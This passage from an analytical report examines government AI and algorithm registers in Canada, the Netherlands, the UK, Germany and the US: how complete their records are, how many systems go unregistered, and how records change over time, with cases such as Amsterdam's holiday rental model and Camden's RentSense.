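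The Secretariat seems to have adopted at least the approval step, since its current page tells departments to review, approve and update their AIAs. The revised questions, listed in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), ask whether the training data represents the people served, whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, and how badly the system could affect someone by wrongly including or overlooking them. The last question applies directly to the unemployment model's worst case. The revision also replaces the question about vulnerable clients with one about whether the programme serves "equity denied groups". The new question may be easier to answer consistently, but it still needs interpretation.

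### Can a department score itself?

A department has a reason to score its own system low, because higher levels bring more work and, from Level III, require top-level approval. The score also looks more objective than the judgements behind it. Kaye warns that people can misread scores like these, especially when guidance is thin. The online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, keeps the answers on the user's own computer and lets teams fill it in as many times as they need. A team just above the threshold for a level could use repeated attempts to find a safeguard to add or an answer to soften, and outsiders wouldn't know which it had done.

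The main defence of the AIA is that its questions make a team look for problems before launch, whatever the final score. The published answers give this some support. Employment and Social Development Canada admitted that it had consulted nobody outside the federal government, that the model could not produce reasons for its recommendations, and that it had no process for granting and revoking access. Public Services and Procurement Canada said it planned no process for clients to challenge decisions. These admissions are useful, and a department that cared only about appearances would probably have left them out. But admitting these gaps did not raise either system's impact level.

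It is harder to show that the questions changed anything. Neither assessment describes a design decision that the team reversed because of a question. Departments could provide better evidence by publishing the design-stage answers next to the final ones, since they have to complete both.

The safeguards against a department underestimating its own system's risk are weakest at Level I. The department's own score determines whether the system needs peer review, so a team that underestimates the risk can also avoid the expert who might have noticed the mistake. At Level II and above, the department picks the reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Working with the Treasury Board's team is optional, and the assistant deputy minister who gives approval works inside the department.

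The Secretariat could reduce this problem by having an independent reviewer re-score a sample of Level I assessments every year. Outsiders can already do some re-scoring, because the two assessments above show the points beside the answers. But they need facts to dispute an answer, and a paragraph pasted into six fields gives them very few.

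## What the records ask for and what agencies write in them

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment produces a score, but most registers only have a form, and the agency decides how much to write in each field. The first two records examined here are for tools that rank cases for staff. Amsterdam's record covers a model the city built itself, and the one from Camden, a London borough, covers a supplier's software that the borough was trialling.

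### Amsterdam's holiday rental model

People in Amsterdam may rent out their home to tourists for up to 30 nights a year, to at most four guests at a time. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected violations, and the model ranked the most likely violations first. The table summarises the city's Algorithm Register record for the model, *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*.

| Field | What a reader learns | What stays unknown |
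|---|---|---|
| Category and status | Impactful, out of use | When and why the city stopped using it |
| Begin date | July 2022 | How long regular use lasted |
| Contact | A city mailbox | Which official was responsible |
| Goal and impact | The model estimates the risk that a reported home breaks the rules, based on five years of cases | How many reports it ranked, and how many led to a penalty |
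| Considerations | "Field not filled in" | Why the city chose a model, and what else it considered |
| Human intervention | Staff see the reasons for each estimate, investigate and decide | How often staff departed from the ranking, and whether they ever opened low-ranked reports |
| Risk management | The city evaluates the model's reliability during a pilot | The results |
| Impact assessment | "Field not filled in", though another field links to a city document | Whether the city assessed the effects on privacy or human rights |
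| Data | Occupants' names, birth dates and moves, details of the building, past cases | Which of these the model used |
| Technical design | The type of model and how it explains its estimates | How often it was wrong |

The technical description is the most detailed part. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A method called SHAP estimates how much each piece of information raised or lowered the result for a particular address. The city explains how it tried to prevent overfitting, where a model matches old cases so closely that it does badly on new ones. But it gives no error rate, and its statement that a random forest can "closely approximate reality" is about random forests in general.

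The list of data includes occupants' names, but readers can't tell from the record whether the model used them or staff merely saw them on the screen. The difference matters a good deal because a name can suggest a person's ethnic background.

The dates are also confusing. According to DutchNews' *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020), the city's executive board approved an experiment with the algorithm in February 2020. The record's begin date is more than two years later, so it probably marks the start of regular use. The city has since retired the system, but the record's text on risk management still describes the pilot in the present tense.

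Amsterdam's record has no information on cost, appeals or legal basis, and no end date. The Dutch template has no separate field for cost or appeals, which accounts for those two gaps. Amsterdam left out the other two items, and a reader could easily miss that. According to the manual from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, the website hides some fields when they are empty, including the description of the legal basis. The manual also says the site always shows the end date and the link to the law, but neither appears in Amsterdam's record. The legal basis should not have been hard to supply, since The Hague's record for a similar tool in the Algorithm Register names the tourist rental law and explains what it requires of the municipality.

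### Camden's rent arrears tool

Camden Council voluntarily published a record for RentSense in January 2025. The software analyses council tenants' rent payments and gives each housing officer a weekly list of tenants to contact. The record has 50 fields, which the table groups by subject.

| Part of the form | What a reader learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and supplier | The responsible manager's job title, and the supplier, Mobysoft | The price |
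| Purpose and scale | Camden's tenants owed nearly £18 million in December 2023, and the pilot lasts six months | How many tenants and officers the pilot covers |
| Alternatives | Camden tried another product and found it harder to use | Which product |
| Role in decisions | Officers see a reason for each name, such as "Arrangement Broken", and decide what to do | How often they disagree with the list |
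| Appeals | "Not applicable" | How a tenant can get a mistake corrected |
| Model | It uses machine learning to predict who will pay | The version, the factors and their weights |
| Performance | "Accuracy is typically 95%+", according to Mobysoft | What the figure measures, and the result in Camden |
| Data | Payment dates, types and amounts | The exact data points |
| Assessments | Camden completed a privacy assessment and an AI risk form in March 2024 | What its planned bias check found |
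| Risks | Seven risks and Camden's response to each | How likely they are |

Camden's record is clearer than Amsterdam's about names. Officers see tenants' names and contact details on the screen, but the algorithm does not process them. Camden knows much less about the model, because Mobysoft treats how it works as its intellectual property. Camden says so in several fields and lists its lack of knowledge as a risk.

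The council's main response to that risk is that Mobysoft receives no sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. This is only partly reassuring, because the software has data on when housing benefit pays part of the rent, and a drop in that benefit is one of the listed reasons for contacting a tenant. People who receive the benefit may differ from other tenants in age, health or family situation. Camden sensibly planned to compare the recommendations with equalities data it already held, but the record has no results.

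A reader can learn very little from the 95% figure. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 tenants will miss a payment. A model that predicts everyone will pay is right 950 times, so it is 95% accurate without finding any of the 50. Another model might list 50 tenants, of whom 25 miss a payment. It wrongly lists 25 people and overlooks another 25, so it is also 95% accurate, although half its list is wrong. Camden includes both types of error among its risks. A reader would need the rate of each to judge how well the model works.

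Camden entered "not applicable" under appeals on the grounds that the software produces a list of people to contact about existing debts and doesn't make decisions. But a tenant can receive an unnecessary call about debt, or miss out on early help because the software ranked them too low. The form has no field for the legal basis or the cost. The page lists no updates since publication, so readers can't tell whether the six-month pilot ended or whether Camden bought the product.

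### What registers around the world have fields for

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from national registers and two international databases, which together cover 72 countries. They searched for registers in June and July 2026 and left out those run by a single city or agency. They matched differently worded forms to 23 common fields, treating "human intervention" and "human review required", for example, as the same field. The main comparison appears to cover 16 forms, although Das and Guha also mention 17.

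| Field | Registers that have it, according to Das and Guha |
|---|---|
| System name, responsible organisation | All |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, stage of development or use | 14 each |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| Appeals | 1 (US) |

The counts for risks and appeals are probably too low, because the British form that Camden completed has a field for each. Das and Guha may have used the summary data behind the UK's search page instead of the full records. This would also explain why they found British records almost 100% complete. Even with this correction, few registers have fields for the information a person would need to challenge a system.

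The forms also have less in common than their similar names suggest. For each pair of registers, Das and Guha divided the number of fields found in both by the number found in at least one. The average was 0.53. Registers that started within two years of each other were only slightly more alike than the rest (0.54 against 0.50), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is little sign that governments are settling on a common form.

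A long form can be half empty and a short one full because the extra questions are usually harder. Any agency can enter a system's name and its own. To complete a field on external evaluation, it must have commissioned an evaluation, found the report and decided that it can publish the result. One way to compare forms of different lengths is to multiply the share of the 23 fields that a register has by its completion rate:

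| Register | Fields, out of 23 | Completion | Filled fields as a share of all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | 21 | 54.9% | 50% |
| Singapore | 8 | 100% | 35% |
| Argentina | 5 | 100% | 22% |

The US inventory does best here despite having the lowest completion rate of all the registers, but its records may not cover the most important subjects. It is the only register credited with asking about appeals, and Das and Guha list appeals among the fields that US agencies often leave blank.

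Some of these blanks may be legitimate. US agencies have to answer certain questions only for high-impact uses, and it is unclear whether Das and Guha allowed for this. Nearly 45% of the US records describe systems still in development, which can't yet have results from everyday use. In the Dutch register, 91% of the systems are in operation, so Dutch agencies should find it easier to complete their records.

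Lists for the same country can also contain different systems. The UK's register had 133 records and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database, had 135 for the UK, but Das and Guha could match only six. They checked by hand 490 possible matches across all countries and confirmed 81. The true overlap may be larger, since agencies often list the same system under different names.

### Canada's AI Register

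The form for Canada's AI Register includes fields for a system's purpose, main users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and developer. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 records and found that 86.3% of the systems are for government employees. About 44% were in development and 39% in production. Departments had built 43.3% themselves and obtained 38.1% from outside suppliers, most often Microsoft.

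The information about data is patchy. In 24.4% of the records, the department doesn't state what data practices apply. Others give the location of the files but not their contents, with answers such as "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint" (a file-sharing system).

A tool for employees can still seriously affect other people. The border agency's SSAName3, which helps officers identify high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Travellers bear the consequences of a mistaken match, but the record contains almost nothing about how officers check matches.

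Das and colleagues also looked at how departments wrote about uncertainty. Some called their system a pilot or an experiment. Others emphasised accuracy and reliability, even for tasks where mistakes are likely. One tool, for instance, automatically verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers "when certain criteria are met", but the record doesn't list the criteria. Many records did not mention errors or limits. Departments rarely described how they train staff to interpret a system's output, or when staff should overrule it.

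The study concludes that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and hides the human judgement needed to use it. The form explains many of these omissions. None of the fields that the study lists is for training, error rates or human review, so an official could complete them all conscientiously and still leave these subjects out. The register also includes the unemployment benefit model from the previous section, and its record describes the model as finding claims that a recalculation would not change. The form has no obvious place for the 90% accuracy figure that the department gave in its AIA.

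The study's counts are more reliable than its judgements about tone. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the four authors then settled disagreements by discussion, without measuring how often independent readers would agree. They also studied only the register, so a department may train its staff well without mentioning it there.

### Blank fields in the Netherlands and Germany

The records in the early Dutch register were much worse than today's. In a 2023 bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, Janssen found that 54.86% of the register's fields were empty. The share was 83% in Utrecht's records and 61% in Amsterdam's. Only a third of the longer texts that Janssen tested met the readability target.

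The thesis also reports that only about 15% of "typed" fields, which need a particular format such as a date or web address, were correct, but it seems to count blanks as errors. The web address field was 88.89% empty and 8.55% correct. These percentages fit a total of 117 records, of which 13 had a web address and ten had a valid one. When agencies entered an address, it was therefore valid about three-quarters of the time, and missing answers were a much bigger problem than badly formatted ones.

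The ministry changed the form and the software soon afterwards. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), the software has shown officials a progress bar since November 2023 and error messages about incomplete fields since December 2023. New records have had to follow the final version of the standard since February 2024, but existing ones can stay in their old format. Das and Guha found that Dutch records were about 84% complete by mid-2026.

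The improvement is probably real, but the two studies counted fields differently and the form changed between them. Janssen's list includes an appeal-procedure field that the current standard no longer has. Removing a field that agencies leave blank raises the completion rate without giving readers any more information.

Agencies can leave important fields empty. The Dutch interior ministry blocks publication if a record lacks basics such as a name, description, status or contact, but not if the fields on risk and human involvement are blank. One record in the country's Algorithm Register describes a model that values property for tax. The model is in use and classed as impactful, but the impact assessment field is empty. Most users interviewed about the register found it clear, easy to use and reliable. Among the improvements they requested most often, the first listed was fewer empty and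 badly completed fields.

Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues audited the two closest substitutes. One is MaKI, the federal government's "marketplace of AI opportunities", which had 115 active systems in May 2026. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists about 1,300 AI projects, mainly from research and industry. The auditors turned a 2025 proposal for a German national register into a checklist and marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or "no access". They used "no access" for things outsiders can't check, such as how a platform controls access to its data.

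MaKI has fields for a data protection assessment, but they were empty for every system the auditors analysed, with no reason given. Plattform Lernende Systeme has no such fields. Readers learn nothing about these assessments from either platform. To fix this, agencies would need to fill in MaKI's fields, while Plattform Lernende Systeme would need to add a field. The audit marks MaKI's empty fields "partially" fulfilled, which seems generous. It also gives every item the same weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. The auditors acknowledge this and discuss the serious gaps separately.

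A field's design also affects the quality of the answers. MaKI's list of AI methods mixes techniques with areas of application, so two agencies could easily label the same system differently. Eurocities, a network of European cities, has developed a standard that separates training data from the data a system uses in operation, and includes fields for known bias in the data and for how people can object. These fields would have captured some of what is missing from Amsterdam's record, but cities take part voluntarily and can answer in any form they like.

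### Telling empty, vague and false answers apart

Empty fields are the easiest to find because a program can count them. The program needs the blank form for comparison, since websites such as the Dutch one hide some empty fields. The count doesn't show whether the agency forgot the question, didn't know the answer, decided to withhold it or thought it didn't apply. Camden's entry for the model version, "Unknown (supplier did not share)", would count as complete, although it only explains why the version is missing. Peljto and colleagues cite a recommendation that agencies should have to explain missing information. A short list of standard reasons would make those explanations easy to count.

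A vague answer also counts as complete, so somebody has to read it. Under risk management for its tourist rental tool, The Hague wrote in the Algorithm Register that it was updating its privacy statement, had registered the algorithm and communicated about its work online. The city named no risk. A useful test is whether an answer could be pasted into the record for almost any other system. The Hague's answer could, and so could Camden's description of its pilot as "small scale and controlled", but Camden's list of seven risks could not.

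Software can help by searching for identical passages, like the paragraph that Employment and Social Development Canada used six times in its AIA. But the Algorithm Register offers Dutch municipalities ready-made descriptions from suppliers, and two towns with the same product can reasonably describe its technology in the same words. Their entries should still differ on details such as how many cases the tool handles and who checks the results. Asking for a number or a date in these fields would make it harder to answer vaguely.

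Wrong answers sometimes show up as contradictions within a record. Janssen found one in which the agency answered "false" when asked whether the algorithm used the national population register, then wrote in the next field that it did. Comparing a record with an outside source can also raise doubts, as with the date of Amsterdam's pilot. A mismatch like this is a reason to ask the agency, but it doesn't prove an error, because a begin date can mean several things. Other answers were true when the agency wrote them but are now out of date.

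A consistent falsehood is much harder to detect from outside. An agency may write that a person checks every result, when in practice staff approve whatever the system suggests. Janssen gives parking fines as an example of a check that outsiders can't verify. An auditor could measure how often staff reject the system's output and test whether they notice deliberately wrong cases. Supplier figures can be simpler to check. Camden has both RentSense's weekly lists and its tenants' later payments, so it could calculate how many tenants the software wrongly listed and how many it missed, and publish both numbers next to Mobysoft's 95%.

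## Finding the systems that are missing

Anyone reading a register online can see when a record has an empty field, but they can't tell from the register alone which systems have no record. Measuring coverage requires a count of the systems in use, which governments mostly don't have.

### Why nobody has the full list

In the 2022–23 session, a member of the Tweede Kamer asked how many high-risk algorithms Dutch central government used. The government replied that it did not know, and that the number would have to come from the register as agencies filled it in. But a total taken from the register can't show whether the register is complete.

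British ministers have given similar answers. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government had or planned a register of AI systems. In *Government Departments*, Murray (2026) answered for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and pointed to the ATRS. Eleven days later, in response to a question about how many AI tools were in live use, Murray said that departments were using more and more of them, but that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" that counted them all.

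In November 2026 the digital minister told Parliament that the government did not centrally track the models departments use. The Cabinet Office is planning a repository, but its usefulness will depend on whether departments have to report to it and whether outsiders can read it.

Each British organisation maps its own tools, so the ATRS team has no independent list that would reveal any tool that everybody forgot. A House of Lords committee found that, for outsiders, the lack of a central repository of tools makes it "virtually impossible to find out where and how they are being used". Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) quotes this passage in asking for the ATRS to become law.

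### What the British count shows

The ATRS started slowly. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, reported that about 37% of the 87 government bodies it surveyed, or 32, had deployed AI. The repository then held seven records. According to Computer Weekly, only eight of 32 respondents said they were "always or usually compliant" with the standard. These respondents were probably the 32 bodies already using AI. Use of the standard was only just becoming compulsory, and some of these bodies may have had no tool within its scope, but seven records is still few for 32 bodies.

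A year later, the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, returned to the subject. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the committee counted 33 records in January 2025 and concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. DSIT agreed that departments should publish more. The committee was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector, and asked it to report back within six months on departments' compliance. DSIT's permanent secretary wrote to the committee about its recommendations on 18 November 2025, nearly eight months after the report.

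| Date | ATRS records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | Data in Government |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| Mid-2026 | 133 | Das and Guha |
| 23 November 2026 | 157 | The repository on GOV.UK |

The April 2026 date is approximate because the article that gives the figure is undated. On these numbers, agencies added about six records a month between May 2025 and April 2026, and four to five a month after that. The slowdown could mean that agencies had worked through their backlog or had lost interest.

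Publication has also come in bursts. A minister's letter to a member of the Lords, DSIT's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), reports that 14 records were published on 17 December 2024. The Lords had debated a bill on automated decisions four days earlier, and a month later the batch made up over 40% of all published records. Officials must have drafted the records well before the debate, but the attention may have helped to get them published.

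Official statements conflict on the number of records. A minister's answer in July 2025 put it at over 70 (Clark 2025, *Public Sector*). Four months later, another official statement put it at "over 36" (Murray 2025, *Public Sector*). The second figure is almost certainly out of date. It equals the 26 central and ten devolved or local records that the ATRS team described in May as recent additions, so somebody may have copied the size of that batch instead of the total.

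The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March that year, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it succeeded. Meeting this target did not require full coverage, because a department that had overlooked half its tools could meet it by publishing records for the other half. The promise also left out the departments' associated public bodies and any tool that a department adopted after March 2025.

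The number of records each organisation has published hints at where systems may be missing. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* collected 136 records from 73 public bodies, fewer than two each on average. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the benefits system, had six, and no body had more. The Money and Pensions Service, a far smaller body that gives free guidance on money, had five. Amsterdam had 69 records on the Dutch national register in June 2026, though the city includes minor systems that British departments need not register. DWP may have few tools in scope, or may be withholding some under the exemptions, but it would be a good place to start for a researcher with time to investigate one department.

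The spending controls should make new tools harder to miss. Murray describes a rule that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for an in-scope tool. The government's guidance is less strict, since it lets a team answer "no" and explain why. Either way, the control secures only a promise to publish, so somebody has to check later that the team published the record.

### Searching from outside

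One way to find missing systems is to file a freedom-of-information request. When somebody requested information about AI use across the Scottish Government, officials refused because answering would cost more than the £600 limit. The information was spread across departments, so staff would have had to ask many teams. Officials suggested narrowing the request to one business area. Freedom-of-information requests are therefore least useful for finding out which systems exist, because they work best when the requester already has some idea where a system is.

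Dutch cities had similar trouble. Of the ten cities in Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025), only Nijmegen fulfilled the group's information request within the legal limit of four weeks. The group also found that the cities' own inventories of algorithms were "clearly not in good shape". If a city hasn't listed its algorithms, officials can disclose only those they remember or can find in time.

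Procurement notices are available even when an agency won't answer questions, because public bodies normally have to announce large purchases. Computer Weekly notes that the British government had hundreds of AI-related contracts when the ATRS was nearly empty. A contract gives researchers a supplier and a buyer to ask about, but the number of contracts is a poor estimate of the number of systems. One contract can cover several tools or only advice, and a model that an agency's own analysts build may not need a contract. The Public Accounts Committee describes a deal with Microsoft that offers discounted products to every part of the public sector. A single agreement like that could put AI into hundreds of organisations. A supplier can also add an AI feature to software that an agency already pays for, without any new notice.

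Parliamentary questions are free and ministers are expected to answer them, but the answers above show how easily a minister can refer the questioner back to the register. The questions are more useful for establishing what the government doesn't know. A narrow question about one named tool is harder to answer in general terms.

Journalists have found systems that no register listed. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) reported on an investigation by Dutch broadcasters nearly two years before the national register opened. Anton Ekker, a lawyer who had successfully challenged the government's SyRI profiling system in court, responded that there was "no clear picture of what municipalities are doing". The figure of 25 is a minimum because the reporters may have missed some municipalities. Reporters also look for systems that might harm people,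 so their findings are little help in estimating how many harmless systems are missing.

Agencies sometimes disclose a system in a document unrelated to registers. DWP's annual accounts revealed that it was using a machine learning algorithm to flag benefit payments as possibly fraudulent, and to stop some before they went out. Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns* adds that the department planned to extend the pilot without having published an analysis of its effects on equality. Accounts are a good place to search because auditors examine them and departments like to report savings from fraud detection. The Public Accounts Committee has suggested that every organisation's annual report could cover its progress with digital technology and AI. If the Cabinet Office adopted the idea, researchers could compare these reports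 with each organisation's records.

Anyone can also count organisations instead of systems, by checking a government's list of its agencies for those that have published nothing. Research cited in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* found that roughly half or more of US federal agencies had not published their required inventories. This check is quick and hard to dispute, but it misses an agency that publishes one harmless record and leaves out ten others. An agency with no records may also have no AI.

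### What audits found in the Netherlands

The Dutch register has grown much faster than the British one. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024) reports that the Dutch register had 109 records at its launch in December 2022 and 291 in mid-February 2024. The register had 1,034 records in July 2025, 1,421 in April 2026 and 1,450 in June 2026.

Growth was fastest from September to December 2025, when agencies added about 65 records a month. They then added about 29 a month until April. Central government departments had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, so the deadline may have sped up registration, but the monthly totals don't separate departments from municipalities.

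The register has also come to depend less on a few cities. In February 2024 Amsterdam had 40 records, Utrecht 38, The Hague 29 and Rotterdam 11, together about 41% of the total. By June 2026 Amsterdam had added 29 records, but its share had fallen from 14% to just under 5% because so many other organisations had joined.

A register can grow and still cover very few of the algorithms in use. In December 2024, Open State, a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, estimated that agencies had published only 2% of the impactful algorithms they used, and it called the promise of a complete register in 2025 unachievable (Open State, 2024). Ministries had supplied just 4% of the records. The 2% figure is only as reliable as the estimate of how many impactful algorithms agencies use, but even if the true total were half that estimate, coverage would be only 4%.

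Rotterdam offers firmer evidence because auditors searched the organisation for algorithms. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that the city's register listed eight high-risk and 12 low-risk algorithms in mid-September, apparently of 2024. A follow-up investigation by the Rotterdam Court of Auditors, the city's independent audit office, had identified more than 60, some of them very advanced. The register therefore covered at most about a third of the city's algorithms.

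That fraction has weaknesses too. The auditors and the city may have divided systems differently, and the auditors may have counted some that the city's rules didn't require it to register. If the auditors missed algorithms that were also missing from the register, the true share is lower. But the comparison is much more useful than a national guess, because officials can check each algorithm the auditors found and either register it or explain why not.

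Rotterdam's coverage was far higher than Open State's 2%, which is unsurprising because the city had an internal register and had already been audited. At the time, only about 90 municipalities had published anything on the national register, so most of the country's municipalities had zero coverage unless they used no algorithms.

*Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), the full report behind the Bits of Freedom study, compares public documents with the national register for the ten largest cities. It mainly examines compliance with European privacy law, so it is better evidence of disorder in the cities' administration than of how many algorithms are missing. Large cities also have more specialist staff than small towns, so the problems may be worse elsewhere. Bits of Freedom wants the law to make registration compulsory. That would probably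 bring in organisations that have published nothing, but cities still couldn't register algorithms they don't know they have.

### Canada's two lists

Canada publishes two federal lists, one of Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) and one of AI systems, and the second is far longer. The Treasury Board counted five published AIAs in 2022, and Kaye counted 22 in August 2024. The AI Register opened in November 2025 with 409 systems, more than 18 for every AIA in Kaye's count.

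Most of the difference is legitimate, because the AIA duty covers only production systems that are used in administrative decisions. Roughly 160 of the systems in the AI Register were in production, and many do office work such as searching documents or translating text. Others may be too old for the duty to apply.

Some systems belong only on the list of published AIAs, because a department may have to publish an AIA for a simple rule-based tool that nobody would call AI. The two lists would therefore overlap only in part, even if departments complied perfectly.

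Researchers can look for missing AIAs by identifying which production systems in the AI Register affect decisions about people. They can't tell from a system's main users alone, because an employee may be using it to decide somebody's benefit claim. SSAName3, the border agency's tool for identifying high-risk travellers, would be a sensible place to start. If it had no AIA, the agency might have a good reason, such as the Directive's exclusion of national security systems, but outsiders could ask what it was. The Treasury Board could make this work unnecessary by having departments add to each record a link to the AIA or the reason none is needed.

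The AI Register has records from only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, and those 42 average nearly ten records each. Many of the others are small tribunals and commissions that may use little AI. But if 160 of the remaining bodies had just one system each, the register would be about 40% longer.

### Estimating the total from two lists

The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a pond can also estimate how many systems two registers have both missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

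Call the number of systems on the first list A, the number on the second B, the number on both M, and the unknown total N. If a system's presence on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list as it does of all systems:

M ÷ B = A ÷ N, so N = A × B ÷ M

Das and Guha found 133 UK systems in the ATRS repository and 135 in the European catalogue Public Sector Tech Watch, and could verify that six were in both. That gives an estimated total of 133 × 135 ÷ 6, or about 2,990 systems, of which the ATRS would cover 4.4%.

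The result changes drastically with the number of matches:

| True matches | Estimated total | ATRS coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 2,990 | 4.4% |
| 10 | about 1,800 | 7.4% |
| 20 | about 900 | 14.8% |

Names differ so much between the lists that the real number of matches could well be 20. Counting just 14 missed matches, among more than 130 records on each list, would cut the estimate by 70%.

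Even if six is the correct number of matches, chance adds more uncertainty, because a different draw of systems could easily have produced three or ten. A standard 95% range for a count of six is about 2 to 13, which would put the estimated total between about 1,400 and 8,200.

Better matching wouldn't rescue the calculation, because it also assumes that the two lists are independent samples of the same group of systems. The ATRS is compulsory only for central government, and the European catalogue doesn't follow that rule. Suppose Britain had just 600 systems, half in central government and half in local councils. One list favours central government and the other favours councils:

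| | Systems in use | On list A | On list B | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 300 | 120 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Councils | 300 | 12 | 120 | 4.8 |
| Total | 600 | 132 | 132 | 9.6 |

The formula gives 132 × 132 ÷ 9.6, or about 1,800 systems, which is three times the true number. Applying it separately to central government and to councils would give the correct 300 for each, but with so few matches, chance could distort the results even more.

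The estimate can also be too low. A well-publicised tool is more likely than an obscure one to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Systems that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as those of the intelligence agencies, are left out of the estimate. Differences in dates also cause problems, because a catalogue may still describe a pilot that ended years ago, while most ATRS records have been added since 2024.

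Neither 2,990 nor 900 is therefore a usable figure for the number of systems in British government. Together, the two lists describe 262 different systems if six entries match, or 248 if 20 do. Either way, the European catalogue has over 100 unmatched entries that somebody could check against the ATRS's scope rule. Some will be council projects, retired tools or research, but any that a central department still uses and that affects the public probably ought to have a record.

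A sample of thorough audits would give a better estimate than any comparison of two incomplete lists. The National Audit Office could choose 20 public bodies at random, search each one as the Rotterdam auditors did, and calculate the share of in-scope systems that had records. Twenty bodies would leave a wide margin of error, particularly if a few large departments run most of the systems, so it would make sense to audit all the largest departments and sample only the rest.

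## Tracking changes between versions of a register

After publishing a system's record, an agency can rewrite it, move the system to a category with fewer questions, or take the record down. Readers who see only the current page can't tell whether any of this has happened.

### What a register has to keep

To follow one system over time, a reader needs:

- a lasting identifier, so that a renamed system is recognisable as the same one
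- dated versions of the record, so that earlier answers stay readable
- records of retired systems, with the dates when the agency used them
- a reason for each important change, so that readers can tell a change in the system from a correction or a new form

The Dutch national register, which now holds Amsterdam's records, lets readers track some changes. Each record shows the date it was last changed, and the site links to a web archive that copies it daily. According to the Algorithm Register's release notes, search results also show which version of the publication standard each record uses, so readers can check whether an older version lacked a field. Under a change announced in May 2024, the software keeps a draft each time an official saves a record, and the official can go back to an earlier one, but readers have to compare archived copies themselves. They also get few explanations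 for changes, as with Amsterdam's retired holiday rental model.

British teams have to mark a retired tool's record as retired. Helsinki doesn't date its records and has removed at least two. Canada's Open Government Portal dates the published algorithmic impact assessments, but the country's AI Register is too new to have much history. Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms and found that neither kept earlier versions of its records or published a duty to update them.

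US departments are better at keeping old files. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists its inventories for fiscal years 2022 to 2025 on one page. The *Glossary* on DHS AI Explorer, an outside website about the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), points to a library of that department's earlier inventories. But old files are only useful if readers can find the same system in each one.

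### Matching 6,454 records without identifiers

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* is the fullest attempt to track changes between versions of a register. Its title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped and written over. The study compares the combined federal releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 records to 2,133 and then to 3,611.

The 2024 file had no column for identifiers, and 704 records in the 2025 file had no identifier. The researchers therefore matched records within each agency by title. For records that remained unmatched, they calculated a similarity score that gave the title 72% of the weight, the description 20% and the name of the office 8%, and one of them checked the promising pairs by hand. That researcher accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, as the same tool, but rejected a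 match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

Between 2024 and 2025, 1,332 records were linked, and 150 were linked across all three years. The inventory grew by a net 1,478 records between the last two releases, with 801 of the 2024 records and 2,279 of the 2025 records left unmatched. Some of the unmatched records are probably the same systems under new names, so these numbers don't show how many systems ended or began.

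The matched records also show that, of 543 systems in planning or development in 2024, agencies had deployed 75 and retired 128 a year later. Readers could not have learned this if agencies had deleted each record when its project ended.

### How answers disappear

The government sometimes changes the questions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory, used ten fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and, after a change of administration, 36 in 2025. In 2024 it asked whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and the answer was no in more than 60% of the records. In 2025 OMB dropped that question and one about whether documentation was available, and moved common off-the-shelf AI to a separate file.

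Some of the changes helped. OMB added a question on training the people who operate high-impact systems and gave agencies a fixed list of AI techniques to choose from. The share of records that named a technique rose from 44.4% in 2023, when agencies used their own words, to 99.3% in 2025. The answers became less specific, though, because "classical machine learning" covers many of the methods agencies had previously named.

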